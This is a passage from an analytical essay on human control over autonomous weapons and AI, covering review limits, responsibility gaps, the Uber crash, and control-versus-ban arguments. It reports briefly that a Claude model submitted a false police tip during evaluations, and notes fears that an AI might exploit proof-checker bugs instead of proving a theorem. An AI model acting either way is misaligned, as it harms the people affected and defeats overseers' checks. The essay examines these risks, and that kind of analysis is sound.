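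A lost link can also prevent a review after the attack. Small Wars Journal warns that such weapons may leave no operator logs or video, and a drone that explodes on its target usually destroys whatever it recorded. Investigators may then be unable to tell whether the drone attacked a soldier or a farmer, or why. The Asser Institute's *AI Is killing autonomously* (2026) cites a Russian drone, steered by an Nvidia chip, that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia.

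In March 2026 Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the Geneva talks, warned that governments would be "overtaken by technological developments" if they waited (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, Reuters). By Kokhanovskyy's account, the drones near Bakhmut had already outpaced governments in 2024.

### Work that the reviewer cannot judge

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes half the time. In March 2025, the longest time horizon of any model was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 it had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and was doubling about every 3.6 months.

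A reviewer can check an hour's work by redoing it. Redoing 27 hours of work takes more than three working days, and the reviewer can hardly trust the result unchecked, because a model fails about half the time on tasks of that length. If the trend continued for another year, that task length would grow tenfold, to nearly seven working weeks.

Checking work can be much quicker than doing it, though. A program can take days to write but only minutes for a computer to test. AI has improved fastest on work of this kind, partly because developers can train models on answers that a computer can check. The models are weaker on matters of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR had models design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, and that the models were worse than people at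 scoring philosophical arguments. So when a computer can't check the answers, human reviewers have less help with work that contains more errors.

Mathematics shows how far people can rely on work they have not read. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), versions in ordinary mathematical prose came to more than 250,000 pages. At five minutes a page, reading one would take ten years of full-time work.

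The Lean community certified the proof the next day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, lists four requirements: the formal statement must express what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, the code must compile, the code must prove that exact statement, and the proof must be valid. Human judgement matters most for the first requirement, which concerns a statement of a few lines that experts in number theory had examined carefully.

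Computers can do most of the remaining checking. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Small programs called kernels do this work. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that volunteers ran several independently written kernels, and that one checked the whole proof in about 28 minutes.

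The kernels can have bugs too. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people feared an AI might exploit one instead of proving its theorem. Breitner had therefore written a checker with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, and the volunteers used it on Alpöge's code.

The computer checks only what the code states, so someone still has to read the statement. In October 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. In around 38 of these, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage from the mathematics blog Xena that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes. Lean's kernel would accept such code as long as its proofs were valid. The check also does not explain why a theorem is true. Rubinstein's (2026) human-readable guide to the Riemann proof,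 *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove.

A computer could check a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis using mathematics alone, but it could not check whether a target is lawful that way. Someone would first have to state the legal question formally, and nobody has defined "excessive" civilian harm precisely enough for that. Even with an agreed formula, the computer could confirm only that the conclusion followed from the information it had. If the intelligence about who is in a building is a day old, a strike based on valid reasoning can still kill a family there.

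Computers can check some narrower rules, such as a ban on dropping bombs within 500 metres of any listed hospital. These checks are worth doing, but somebody has to keep the list up to date, and a strike on a school could still pass.

### Errors that people find too late

People who cannot review a system's action beforehand may still catch an error afterwards. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed on 9 October that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. The tip had been marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", as Fortune and The Business Times reported that month.

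Nobody seems to have been looking at the time. An employee who saw the message could have asked where the model had got its information, so competence was probably not the problem. If detectives had believed the tip, they might have spent those two months investigating an innocent person. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which may prevent a repeat.

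Delay matters much more when an error can't be undone, as with a drone strike, than when it can, as with the blood test that Cigna eventually paid for.

### What the remedies leave uncontrolled

One remedy is to set limits before the system starts, like those on time and area in the 2026 Geneva text. This is the only real option when a weapon is too fast for anyone to intervene, and it works well for a ship's gun over an empty sea. But the Bakhmut swarm also had a set area, and Kokhanovskyy said that the drones would kill everything they saw in it. Limits cover only what people could foresee when they chose them, so if a family drives into the zone ten minutes after launch, their safety depends on the drone's software.

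Limits can do more in an office. An insurer could let its software approve claims by itself but have a doctor review every refusal. The insurer would sometimes pay for unnecessary tests, and it would still need enough doctors to review the refusals.

Sampling reduces the work by leaving most cases unexamined. Ynetnews reported, citing Israeli sources, that the army approved wide use of Lavender after an intelligence unit checked a random sample of its output and put its accuracy at 90 per cent. If a system with that accuracy marks 10,000 people as militants, about 1,000 of them are not. Checking a random sample of 100 would find about ten of these people and leave the other 990 or so on the list. Sampling is also likely to miss rare catastrophic errors. If one of the 10,000 cases contains such an error, the sample has a 1 per cent chance of including it.

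Checking a sample of decisions is more useful to a benefits office than to an army. If the office's staff find that the software misreads one type of payslip, they can reopen every claim that includes that type and pay people what they are owed. An army that finds a similar fault can stop further strikes but cannot undo earlier ones.

Reviewers can also use AI. Around the time of Alpöge's announcement, a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis by a human author appeared online, and within hours readers using AI models had reported problems in it, according to Torres. This is a good use of AI because an expert can check whether each reported problem is real. The result is harder to interpret when the model finds nothing wrong. If one model makes 50 errors in 1,000 outputs and a second catches 80 per cent of them, ten errors get through, and the reviewers do not know which outputs contain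 them. The second model will catch fewer if it has similar weaknesses to the first.

The Riemann checks avoided this difficulty. Sutherland and Rubinstein both used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to run checks on a proof that Claude had helped find, but the kernels determined the result by applying fixed rules of logic. An AI that reviews proposed targets would have no such rules and would have to rely on judgment, which is where METR found models weakest.

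An organisation can also slow the system to the pace of its reviewers. Under the formula, 20 people who need 30 minutes per target can review at most 40 targets an hour, or 960 a day if others relieve them at the end of each shift. That is close to the number of targets struck on the first day in Iran, so such a cap would not necessarily cripple a military campaign. In the benefits office, ten caseworkers could handle 50 claims an hour, as they did before the software arrived.

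Slowing a system down does not help reviewers who cannot judge its output, and even those who can may still defer to it because of automation bias. In war, whether one side can slow down also depends on its enemy. According to Small Wars Journal, if one side fields swarms that attack without approval, others will feel compelled to automate their defences, leaving little time for anyone to de-escalate.

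Insurers and benefits offices have no such excuse, since they hurry mainly to save money. A legislature could set a minimum review time for refusals, which the EU's AI Act does not do. That would rule out reviews of 1.2 seconds, but a doctor could still let the minimum time pass without opening the file.

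## Who is responsible when the person in control could not prevent the harm

Governments and campaigners want human control partly so that someone can always be held responsible for harm. But the person in charge may have had no real chance to prevent it. For example, a drone might kill a family that drove into its attack zone after launch, or an officer with 20 seconds per target might approve a strike on the wrong man. In such cases, it can be unfair to blame the person in charge.

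### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines would cause some harms for which nobody could fairly answer. The argument has four steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manual tells operators what the machine will do, so they answer for normal use and the manufacturer answers for defects. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible, unless the candle exploded.
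3. A machine that keeps learning while in use changes its own rules. It learns by trial and error, so it will make mistakes that neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict.
4. Nobody therefore has enough control over some of its actions to be responsible for them.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. An executive misses an important meeting because the lift leaves them waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer's algorithm was sound but had adjusted itself to the building, so the manufacturer could not have foreseen this mistake.

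Societies already accept that nobody is to blame for some harms. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover into a hole during a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, Matthias would blame nobody and let the public bear the loss. In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) argued that this is unacceptable in war. In his view, killing enemies when nobody is responsible for the decision treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why.

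Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, and asked whom a court should try. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and they could not have predicted this choice if the aircraft learns from experience. The commander sent it into battle but did not choose the target. The aircraft chose the target, but punishing it makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control and too immature to be responsible themselves. He concluded that armies should not use a weapon if nobody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.

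Sparrow's argument about the commander applies only to highly autonomous weapons. He accepted that existing autonomous weapons were still comparable to long-range artillery, whose users are responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. Matthias's argument covers more systems, because users often cannot foresee what a system will do even if it stopped learning before they bought it. But he dismissed statistics too quickly, arguing that an average guarantees nothing about a particular case. An employer who knows that hiring software wrongly rejects one applicant in ten cannot predict which one, but is still responsible for using software with that error rate.

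A control requirement responds to the claim that the commander did not choose the target. If an officer must judge each attack, with enough information and time to refuse it, the officer did choose the target and can answer for it. The tracing condition serves the same purpose by requiring at least one person who can answer for the system. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) presents closing responsibility gaps as the reason for introducing meaningful human control, though Article 36 had other reasons too.

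Both philosophers had anticipated this solution and doubted it would last. Sparrow thought requiring human approval would avoid the problem only until faster combat and vulnerable radio links pushed armies to drop the requirement. He also asked whether a pilot is responsible for a decision based on icons that an AI has labelled friend or foe. Matthias considered software that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Requiring a pathologist to confirm every diagnosis would settle who is responsible, but if one were available, nobody would need the software.

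### The nearest person takes the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish applied the idea to blame. A moral crumple zone is a person who has limited control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. Blaming that person protects the technology's reputation and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it.

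After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, newspapers blamed the operators, who had shut off emergency cooling pumps because they thought there was too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident. The operators clearly made the accident worse, and Elish does not claim they were blameless, but she objects that the public heard mostly about their part in it.

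Regulation can also leave a person responsible for harm they had little chance of preventing. The US rule that makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for an aircraft has stayed the same for decades, while autopilots have taken over most of the flying. Elish notes that the autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the official cause is likely to be human error, even if people generally manage that kind of handover badly.

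Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the manufacturer faced many lawsuits. The technicians could not see the malfunction. Elish also points out that the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had identified the fault, so there was no early rush to blame the technicians.

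### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed the road with her bicycle. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel as the safety driver. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but did not identify what she was or that she was moving into the car's path. The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking would probably have stopped the car in time, Elish reports, but Uber had disabled it and relied on Vasquez to step in.

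The authorities said Vasquez had been streaming a television show on her phone. Her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road because her personal phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It also faulted Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and inadequate measures against automation complacency, the loss of attention that comes from watching a machine that usually works. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019) reported that the agency's chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by Uber.

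The local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the case to another county. In a letter of 4 March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and returned the case. The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that the office gave no further reasons. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family and withdrawn its test cars from Arizona, but it never faced a criminal charge.

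Vasquez was only partly a moral crumple zone. Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* questions whether anyone in her position could be expected to respond instantly. But 5.6 seconds is normally long enough for a driver who is watching the road to brake, although the sensors may have detected Herzberg in the dark before a person could have seen her. Vasquez also chose to look at a phone. People who supervise a machine that rarely fails tend to stop paying attention, and Uber chose to put one person alone in a car with its emergency braking switched off. Vasquez's guilt was no reason to excuse the company for that choice.

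### What the human is there to do

Vasquez's job was to correct the car's errors, and she ended up taking the blame for one. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, argue that lawmakers often add a human to an automated system without deciding what the human is for. They identify nine possible roles:

- correcting errors and bias, or adapting a decision to unusual circumstances;
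- taking over when the system breaks down;
- giving reasons for a decision;
- protecting the dignity of the person it affects;
- answering for the result;
- standing as proof that somebody has done something about the risks;
- slowing the system down;
- keeping a job that a machine could do;
- helping people use the system.

The power a person needs depends on their role. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who explains a decision must understand it but doesn't need to be able to change it, and someone whose only purpose is to absorb liability needs no power.

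The right role for a human also depends on the setting. Dignity may be a good reason to keep a judge in charge of sentencing, even if software could predict reoffending more accurately. It is no reason to put a sailor in charge of a Phalanx gun when the target is an incoming missile rather than a person.

Michigan's unemployment agency shows why a law should specify the human reviewer's role. The agency's software accused people of fraud without human involvement, and a later audit found that 93 per cent of these accusations were wrong. When a person had reviewed the accusation, 44 per cent were wrong. That was a large improvement, but still far too many errors if the reviewer was there to correct them. If the agency had only wanted someone to answer for the decision, having a reviewer would have been enough, whatever the error rate.

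Once a law names the person's role, a regulator can check whether they have the means to perform it. Crootof and her co-authors would give lighter scrutiny to designers who state the role and defend it well, and penalise those who refuse. They doubt many designers will admit to wanting a human to take the blame. They also recommend regulating the whole system, as American railway rules do. Those rules require designers of automatic train control to give operators adequate warning before they have to act, and require companies to record their assumptions about human performance so that others can check them. A similar rule would have required Uber to record how long it expected a safety driver to stay alert.

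### Who else could answer

In war, the obvious person to hold responsible instead of the operator is the commander. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, military commanders can be guilty of crimes by forces under their effective control. This applies if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The rule fits autonomous weapons poorly because it assumes that a subordinate committed a crime, and a drone cannot commit one. Prosecutors would usually have to prove instead that the commander personally launched an unlawful attack with the necessary intent or knowledge. Commanders who honestly expected the weapon to work would probably escape conviction.

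Commanders can also become "crumple zones", taking the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with another vessel, killing ten sailors. Crootof and colleagues recount that the captain had put an error-prone new navigation system into manual mode, without knowing that this removed safeguards. The display showing which station was steering was too small for the helmsmen to notice the problem. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, and he pleaded guilty to a lesser offence. It then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

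A state is responsible for violations by its armed forces whether or not any individual had a guilty mind, and Additional Protocol I can require it to pay compensation. No individual culprit has to be found, but victims can rarely bring a claim themselves, as the Kunduz case showed. Crootof's 2016 article *War Torts* proposed holding states responsible for serious violations by autonomous weapons even when nobody acted intentionally or recklessly.

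Lawmakers could place similar duties on developers. Sparrow, who like Matthias discusses moral and legal responsibility together, objected that a manufacturer who openly discloses a weapon's limits passes responsibility to the army. That may be true of blame, but the law often makes companies pay for harm without finding them at fault, as with defective products. Legislators can therefore close the gap in compensation by deciding who pays, although they cannot make someone guilty in the same way.

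Green's proposal would require a public body to show that its oversight works before it uses an algorithm. This would assign responsibility before anyone came to harm. Officials who approved a system without that evidence would be at fault from the day they approved it, and could not later blame the employee who clicked "confirm".

### Two tests of fair blame

Crootof and colleagues consider it legitimate to hold a person responsible if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. An officer with 20 seconds per target may have the power and the judgement, but not the time, and can take in very little of the information. If the target turns out to be a teacher who shares a militant's name, it would be unfair to blame the officer, since nobody could have discovered that in 20 seconds. The officer would deserve blame, however, for approving the strike if the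 video plainly showed children beside the man. Officers who realise that the reviews are too short should also object, though a junior officer may suffer serious consequences for doing so.

Most of the responsibility falls on the commanders who set the pace. Suppose they know from a test that one name in ten is wrong, and that a 20-second check will catch few of the errors. They cannot say which people will die by mistake, but they have had weeks to think about the policy. This leaves no responsibility gap, even if neither the officer nor the programmer could have prevented a particular death.

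We blame a drunk driver who cannot brake in time for having set out drunk. A commander who sets a drone swarm's zone, time limit and target profile also makes decisions in advance. Suppose the drones destroy a family's lorry because it resembles a military one, and nobody can call them back. Being unable to recall them is a poor excuse if the commander relied on day-old intelligence when a newer report was available, or allowed six hours for a task that needed one.

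The judgement would change if the commander had closed the roads, set a short time limit and used drones that had done well in realistic trials, but the family had slipped past a checkpoint. The state should then compensate the relatives, but nobody would deserve prison. If the developer had hidden trials in which the drones confused the two kinds of lorry, the developer would be to blame.

Sparrow would still object to the case of the careful commander, in which the relatives receive money but nobody is guilty. He accepted that war occasionally produces such accidents, but he objected to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. An army that used swarms every day could cause many such deaths even if each commander was careful.

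### When nobody is watching

The draft that the experts discussed in Geneva in March 2026 stated that responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) welcomed this but added that real accountability requires meaningful human control. The published accounts of the September deletions do not list the draft's statement, so the final report probably keeps it. But without the deleted traceability requirement, investigators will find it harder to establish whose decision caused a death.

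León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a researcher at the Asser Institute, argues that the current proposals leave an enforcement gap where weapons operate without human control and nobody observes them. The law of war and international criminal law rely on human decisions and intent. He regards the soldier who makes a deliberate choice as a legal fiction that is quickly becoming obsolete. He calls for enforceable obligations on states that use unpredictable weapons and liability for the companies that develop them.

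He is right about enforcement, but his own example, the Bakhmut test, does not show that deliberate choice has disappeared. Kokhanovskyy expected the drones to kill everything in their area. People who launch a weapon with that expectation have chosen to kill whoever is there, and the law already forbids such an attack if they don't distinguish between soldiers and civilians. A prosecutor would have more trouble with the evidence, since the attack may leave no record of who was in the area or which unit launched the drones. Making states and companies liable would remove the need to prove intent, but a court would still have to know whose drones they were.

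## Whether a control requirement can do the work of a ban

Making states and companies liable for unlawful deaths would leave autonomous weapons in use, whereas a ban would remove them, at least from the armies that accepted it. Many governments hope that requiring human control could achieve most of what a ban would, without their having to persuade Russia or the United States to accept a ban. That depends mainly on how much control is required.

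### Strict, middle and loose control

A rule that no army may use a weapon without a given kind of control forbids every weapon that cannot be controlled in that way. The stricter the required control, the fewer weapons and uses remain lawful. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* proposes a treaty that would both require meaningful human control and ban weapons that operate without it. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, a disarmament newsletter, records a delegation taking the same view in early 2026.

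A rule that required a person to choose each target shortly before the attack, with enough time and information to refuse, would amount to a ban on autonomous weapons, because these weapons select their own targets.

A middle rule would require commanders to be able to foresee a weapon's effects. It would limit the types of target and the area and duration of use, keep the weapon away from civilians, and require supervision where feasible.

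A loose rule would require only that a commander knowingly launch the weapon and remain responsible for it. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) criticised a Dutch position close to this because it could leave a weapon unrestrained after launch, even among civilians.

| Rule | Ship's gun | Radar-hunting munition | Swarm hunting vehicles in a town | Officer approving a target every 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
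| Strict control | Forbidden unless excepted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Middle control | Permitted | Permitted for a short search with no civilians nearby | Forbidden | Permitted, because the rule limits only what a weapon does by itself |
| Loose control | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Ban on autonomous weapons | Forbidden unless excepted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |

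The last column shows that a strict control requirement covers some practices that a ban does not. For example, an officer who approves names from a list without examining them is not using an autonomous weapon, so a ban would not apply.

A strict control requirement and a ban both need an exception for a gun that defends a ship against missiles, because no officer can choose among incoming missiles one by one. An article on the website Lawfare proposes a ban with an exception for close-in defences like the Phalanx. Amoroso and Tamburrini likewise argue that milder human control may be enough for some systems that shoot down rockets and missiles.

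Sauer, in *Stepping back from the brink*, accepts that ensuring human control and prohibiting autonomous weapons might be "two sides of the same coin" but maintains that they are different approaches. In practice, a ban can cover making and owning a weapon, while a control requirement mostly covers its use. Under the strict control requirement, an army could stockpile drones that have an autonomous mode and promise never to switch it on. A ban also stigmatises the weapon, which governments take seriously. In September 2026, India told the preparatory meeting for the Review Conference that states should avoid stigmatising emerging technologies, according to the United Nations transcript.

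### The argument for accepting control in place of a ban

The argument has four premises:

1. A ban cannot win over the states that matter, meaning those that build and use most of the weapons.
2. A control requirement can win them over.
3. It would prevent most of the harm that a ban would prevent.
4. It leaves a ban possible later.

If all four are true, campaigners should accept a control requirement now and stop holding out for a ban.

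At the September meeting, Singapore took a position close to the first premise. It called a legally binding instrument the "gold standard" but warned that it would hardly be effective if the states with significant capabilities stayed out.

Supporters of a ban can respond by citing the 1997 landmine treaty. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, yet the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) reports a vast decrease in mine victims since the treaty was adopted. A ban can change what armies do, and what their allies will tolerate, even if some states do not sign. Opponents can reply that armies could manage without anti-personnel mines more easily than without drones that keep working when an enemy jams the radio link. The ICRC also says that mines persist because military powers are reluctant to give them up before their potential adversaries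 do.

Suppose the states willing to join a ban would otherwise cause 30 per cent of the harm from autonomous weapons, and the ban prevents all of that share. A control requirement that every state joins and obeys does better only if it prevents more than 30 per cent of the total harm. The governments keenest on a ban mostly do not field large numbers of these weapons, so their share may be well below 30 per cent, which would favour a control requirement. But a loose requirement might prevent only 5 per cent of the harm. A ban would also prevent more harm if stigma restrained some of the states that had refused to join.

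The obvious objection to the second premise is that the great powers have accepted only very weak requirements. The United States and Russia joined the consensus in September 2026 after the experts had deleted several measures that would have specified what control requires. Before the text was adopted, Turkey said that "control and human judgement" set no new legal standard. Norway, which wanted a stronger text, told the preparatory meeting that the limits of acceptable autonomy had yet to be decided.

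The best reply is that a middle rule would require little that armies do not already do. According to the ICRC, armies typically use autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships. Most of these systems operate where there are no civilians, and a person supervises almost all of them in real time. The American directive on autonomy also limits attacks by time and area. A government should find it easier to accept a rule it already follows. Still, the same governments declined to write much of this practice into even a non-binding text, probably because they want to remain free to change what they do.

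**Preventing the harm.** The evidence on automation bias gives reason to doubt that a person watching a screen prevents much harm. This is a serious objection to any rule that relies on reviewers to catch errors, but the middle rule also limits how long and where a weapon can operate. A weapon that stops searching after thirty minutes, or operates only where there are no civilians, will do less harm even if its supervisor is tired or trusts it too much. The third premise is therefore plausible for the middle rule, but not for the loose one, which would permit the swarm in the town.

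The main weakness in the argument is that the evidence for the second premise concerns loose control, while the third premise needs control to be at least moderately strict. The same *C* has to satisfy both. A defender could rescue the argument by finding a rule between the two that the United States and Russia would sign, and negotiators have until 2028 to find one. Until then, the claim that control can replace a ban rests partly on using one phrase for two different rules.

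Once an army has bought a weapon, trained its soldiers to use it and planned its defence around it, a ban would require it to give up much more than before. The ICRC warns that patterns of development and use may become difficult to reverse. According to a Lawfare article, a preventive ban was still possible because armed forces did not yet depend on weapons that search an area for targets, but the opportunity might close within a few years. In November 2026, an Associated Press report on ABC News said that widespread deployment had still not happened, though activists knew of isolated uses.

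A defender of the fourth premise can reply that refusing a weak rule does not stop armies from buying the weapons either. If no ban is available, the weapons will spread with or without a control requirement, and some limits are better than none. This is a good reply when the only alternative is no rule at all, but less good if governments that wanted to act would spend years on a weak text instead of negotiating a ban among themselves.

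ICRAC (2018), the academic committee on robot arms control, proposed that states first renounce fully autonomous weapons and then work out more detailed limits as they came to understand the technology. This order would establish the principle while the details were still in dispute, but the major military powers refuse to take the first step.

### Adding a ban on weapons that target people

The ICRC and Human Rights Watch want governments both to require human control over all autonomous weapons and to ban some of them, especially those that target people.

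In August 2026 the ICRC proposed that the Geneva draft prohibit states from developing or using lethal autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact" of people, or whose target profile represents people. The first phrase closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty. The second would cover a drone that uses a thermal camera to look for a human shape.

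The ICRC's main reason is that a person's legal status can change within seconds. Its position paper compares a soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands with one who is about to shoulder a rifle and fire. The movements may look similar to a sensor, but attacking the first soldier is a crime. There is also no agreed way to surrender. Some countries treat a white flag as surrender, and others only as a request to talk. A wounded soldier may be unable to make any gesture.

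Civilians raise a similar problem, because they lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. The paper gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. Soldiers may attack the thief for taking the weapons to the enemy, but not for stealing them to sell. The difference is the thief's intent, which no target profile can describe.

The ICRC adds that a swarm used against soldiers could violate the prohibition on fighting so as to leave no survivors. Drones that cannot recognise the wounded may strike people an earlier drone has already put out of action. The ICRC also fears such weapons would spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. A police officer may use force only as a last resort, and a weapon that fires at whoever matches a profile cannot judge whether anything else would work.

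According to the position paper, a merchant ship is unlikely to set off a weapon that responds to the signature of a military submarine. But a weapon built to hit utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could also hit families fleeing the fighting in the same model. The ICRC would therefore restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and submarines.

These proposals complement the control requirement. A ban on targeting people would still permit a swarm to hunt armoured vehicles through a crowded town, which a middle control rule would forbid. A control requirement alone might permit a sentry gun that shoots anyone who enters a fenced zone, if its users understood it well and had posted warnings. The ban would forbid that gun without anyone having to assess how much control its users had.

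The proposed wording leaves gaps. It applies only to autonomous weapons, and a state might deny that a drone programmed to recognize one man's face is autonomous. The ICRC's ban also would not prevent strikes on tanks that kill the crew, since the weapon's target profile represents the vehicle. The law of war already makes similar distinctions between people and equipment. The 1997 treaty bans anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle ones, and states restrict the use of lasers and exploding bullets more tightly against people than against equipment.

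A ban on anti-personnel systems is politically more modest than a complete ban, since few armies openly use such weapons now, but its supporters did not make it a condition for starting negotiations. Three days before the experts adopted their report, Human Rights Watch said the ban could be left to the negotiations, and the ICRC said at the preparatory meeting that open questions of this kind should not delay them. Neither the experts' report nor the November conference produced the ban. On 3 December, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, called on states to revisit a specific prohibition on anti-personnel systems.

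Article 36, the disarmament group behind the phrase "meaningful human control", argued for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people in *Targeting people* (2019), citing ethical concerns and growing worry about biased algorithms. In *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), the Jesuit writer Owuamanam makes a humanitarian case for a ban, based on work in the Global South. Owuamanam expects automated force to harm most the people who can neither build such weapons nor resist them.

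### Whether a machine may decide to kill at all

Some supporters of a ban have an objection that better control would not answer. Human Rights Watch (2024), in a submission to the UN Secretary-General, argued that machines which decide whom to kill strip their targets of dignity by turning them into data. It quoted Heyns, the UN rapporteur in 2013, who wrote that people become "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons". On this view, the decision is wrong because nobody has considered the particular person targeted and whether there was an alternative to killing them, even if an officer set the drone's zone and time limit three hours earlier.

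Strict control could address this concern because a person would have to consider each target, but middle control could not. The dignity argument therefore supports either a strict rule or a ban, and anyone who finds it convincing has reason to reject middle control, the compromise that negotiators are most likely to reach.

One objection is that ordinary weapons also kill people whom nobody considered. A gunner who shells a trench does not know who is in it. Defenders of the argument can reply that the gunner's commander at least decided to attack that trench, while an autonomous weapon selects both the target and the location. The reply has some merit, but it makes the difference between the two kinds of weapon one of degree.

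It is harder to decide what to do if the machine turns out to be more accurate. Suppose that attacks by piloted drones in some campaign would kill ten civilians and attacks by autonomous ones would kill six. Someone who opposes the autonomous drones on grounds of dignity has to accept four more deaths to avoid the wrong of killing by machine. They can hold that view consistently, as people do who oppose torture even when it might save lives. But the four people who would die as a result also have a claim to dignity. ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* uses the Martens Clause to frame the underlying question as whether humanity and public conscience allow people to cede life-and-death decisions to machines.

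### The case for relying on existing law

Russia opposes both a ban and new control rules because it considers existing law sufficient. At the preparatory meeting, it also said that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm.

Several legal scholars had developed a fuller version of this position by 2013. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argued that autonomy would arrive gradually, one function at a time, so a ban would have no clear starting point. They preferred national reviews and shared standards that could develop with the technology. Michael Schmitt argued that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves, and that a ban based on speculation would give up uses that might spare civilians.

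The humanitarian claim has a plausible mechanism. Heyns noted that a robot can hold its fire when a frightened soldier may not. Good sensors might also distinguish an ambulance from an armoured car at night, when a gunner could not. If a weapon identifies targets more accurately than the alternatives, the duty to take precautions may oblige a commander to choose it.

The ICRC draws the opposite conclusion from the same duty. If a commander could use a weapon that lets a person intervene, and this would reduce civilian harm, the law may require that weapon instead of an autonomous one. Both readings are consistent with the law, which favours whichever feasible weapon would harm fewer civilians. The disagreement is largely about which weapon that is.

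Those facts are scarce. Russia's statement contains no figures. An article by the think tank TRENDS Research suggests that autonomous weapons might distinguish civilians from combatants, but it also describes Israel's Harop, a loitering munition, as able to strike without exact prior intelligence, which would worry most civilians nearby. The case is strongest for weapons that intercept missiles or attack warships at sea, and the ICRC's proposals would leave these in use.

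The claim that existing law is sufficient has a different problem, which is that governments disagree about what the law requires. For example, they have not agreed on what counts as a single attack. The ICRC treats each selection of a target as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. On this reading, users must be sure before activation that every possible strike will be lawful. The ICRC also thinks that weapons that keep learning after activation are probably already unlawful. Many governments read the law differently, and a treaty could settle such questions. The scholars' best answer is that a treaty might settle them too early, basing its rules on the drones of 2026 and leaving armies with rules that make little sense for later ones.

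### How an inspector could check

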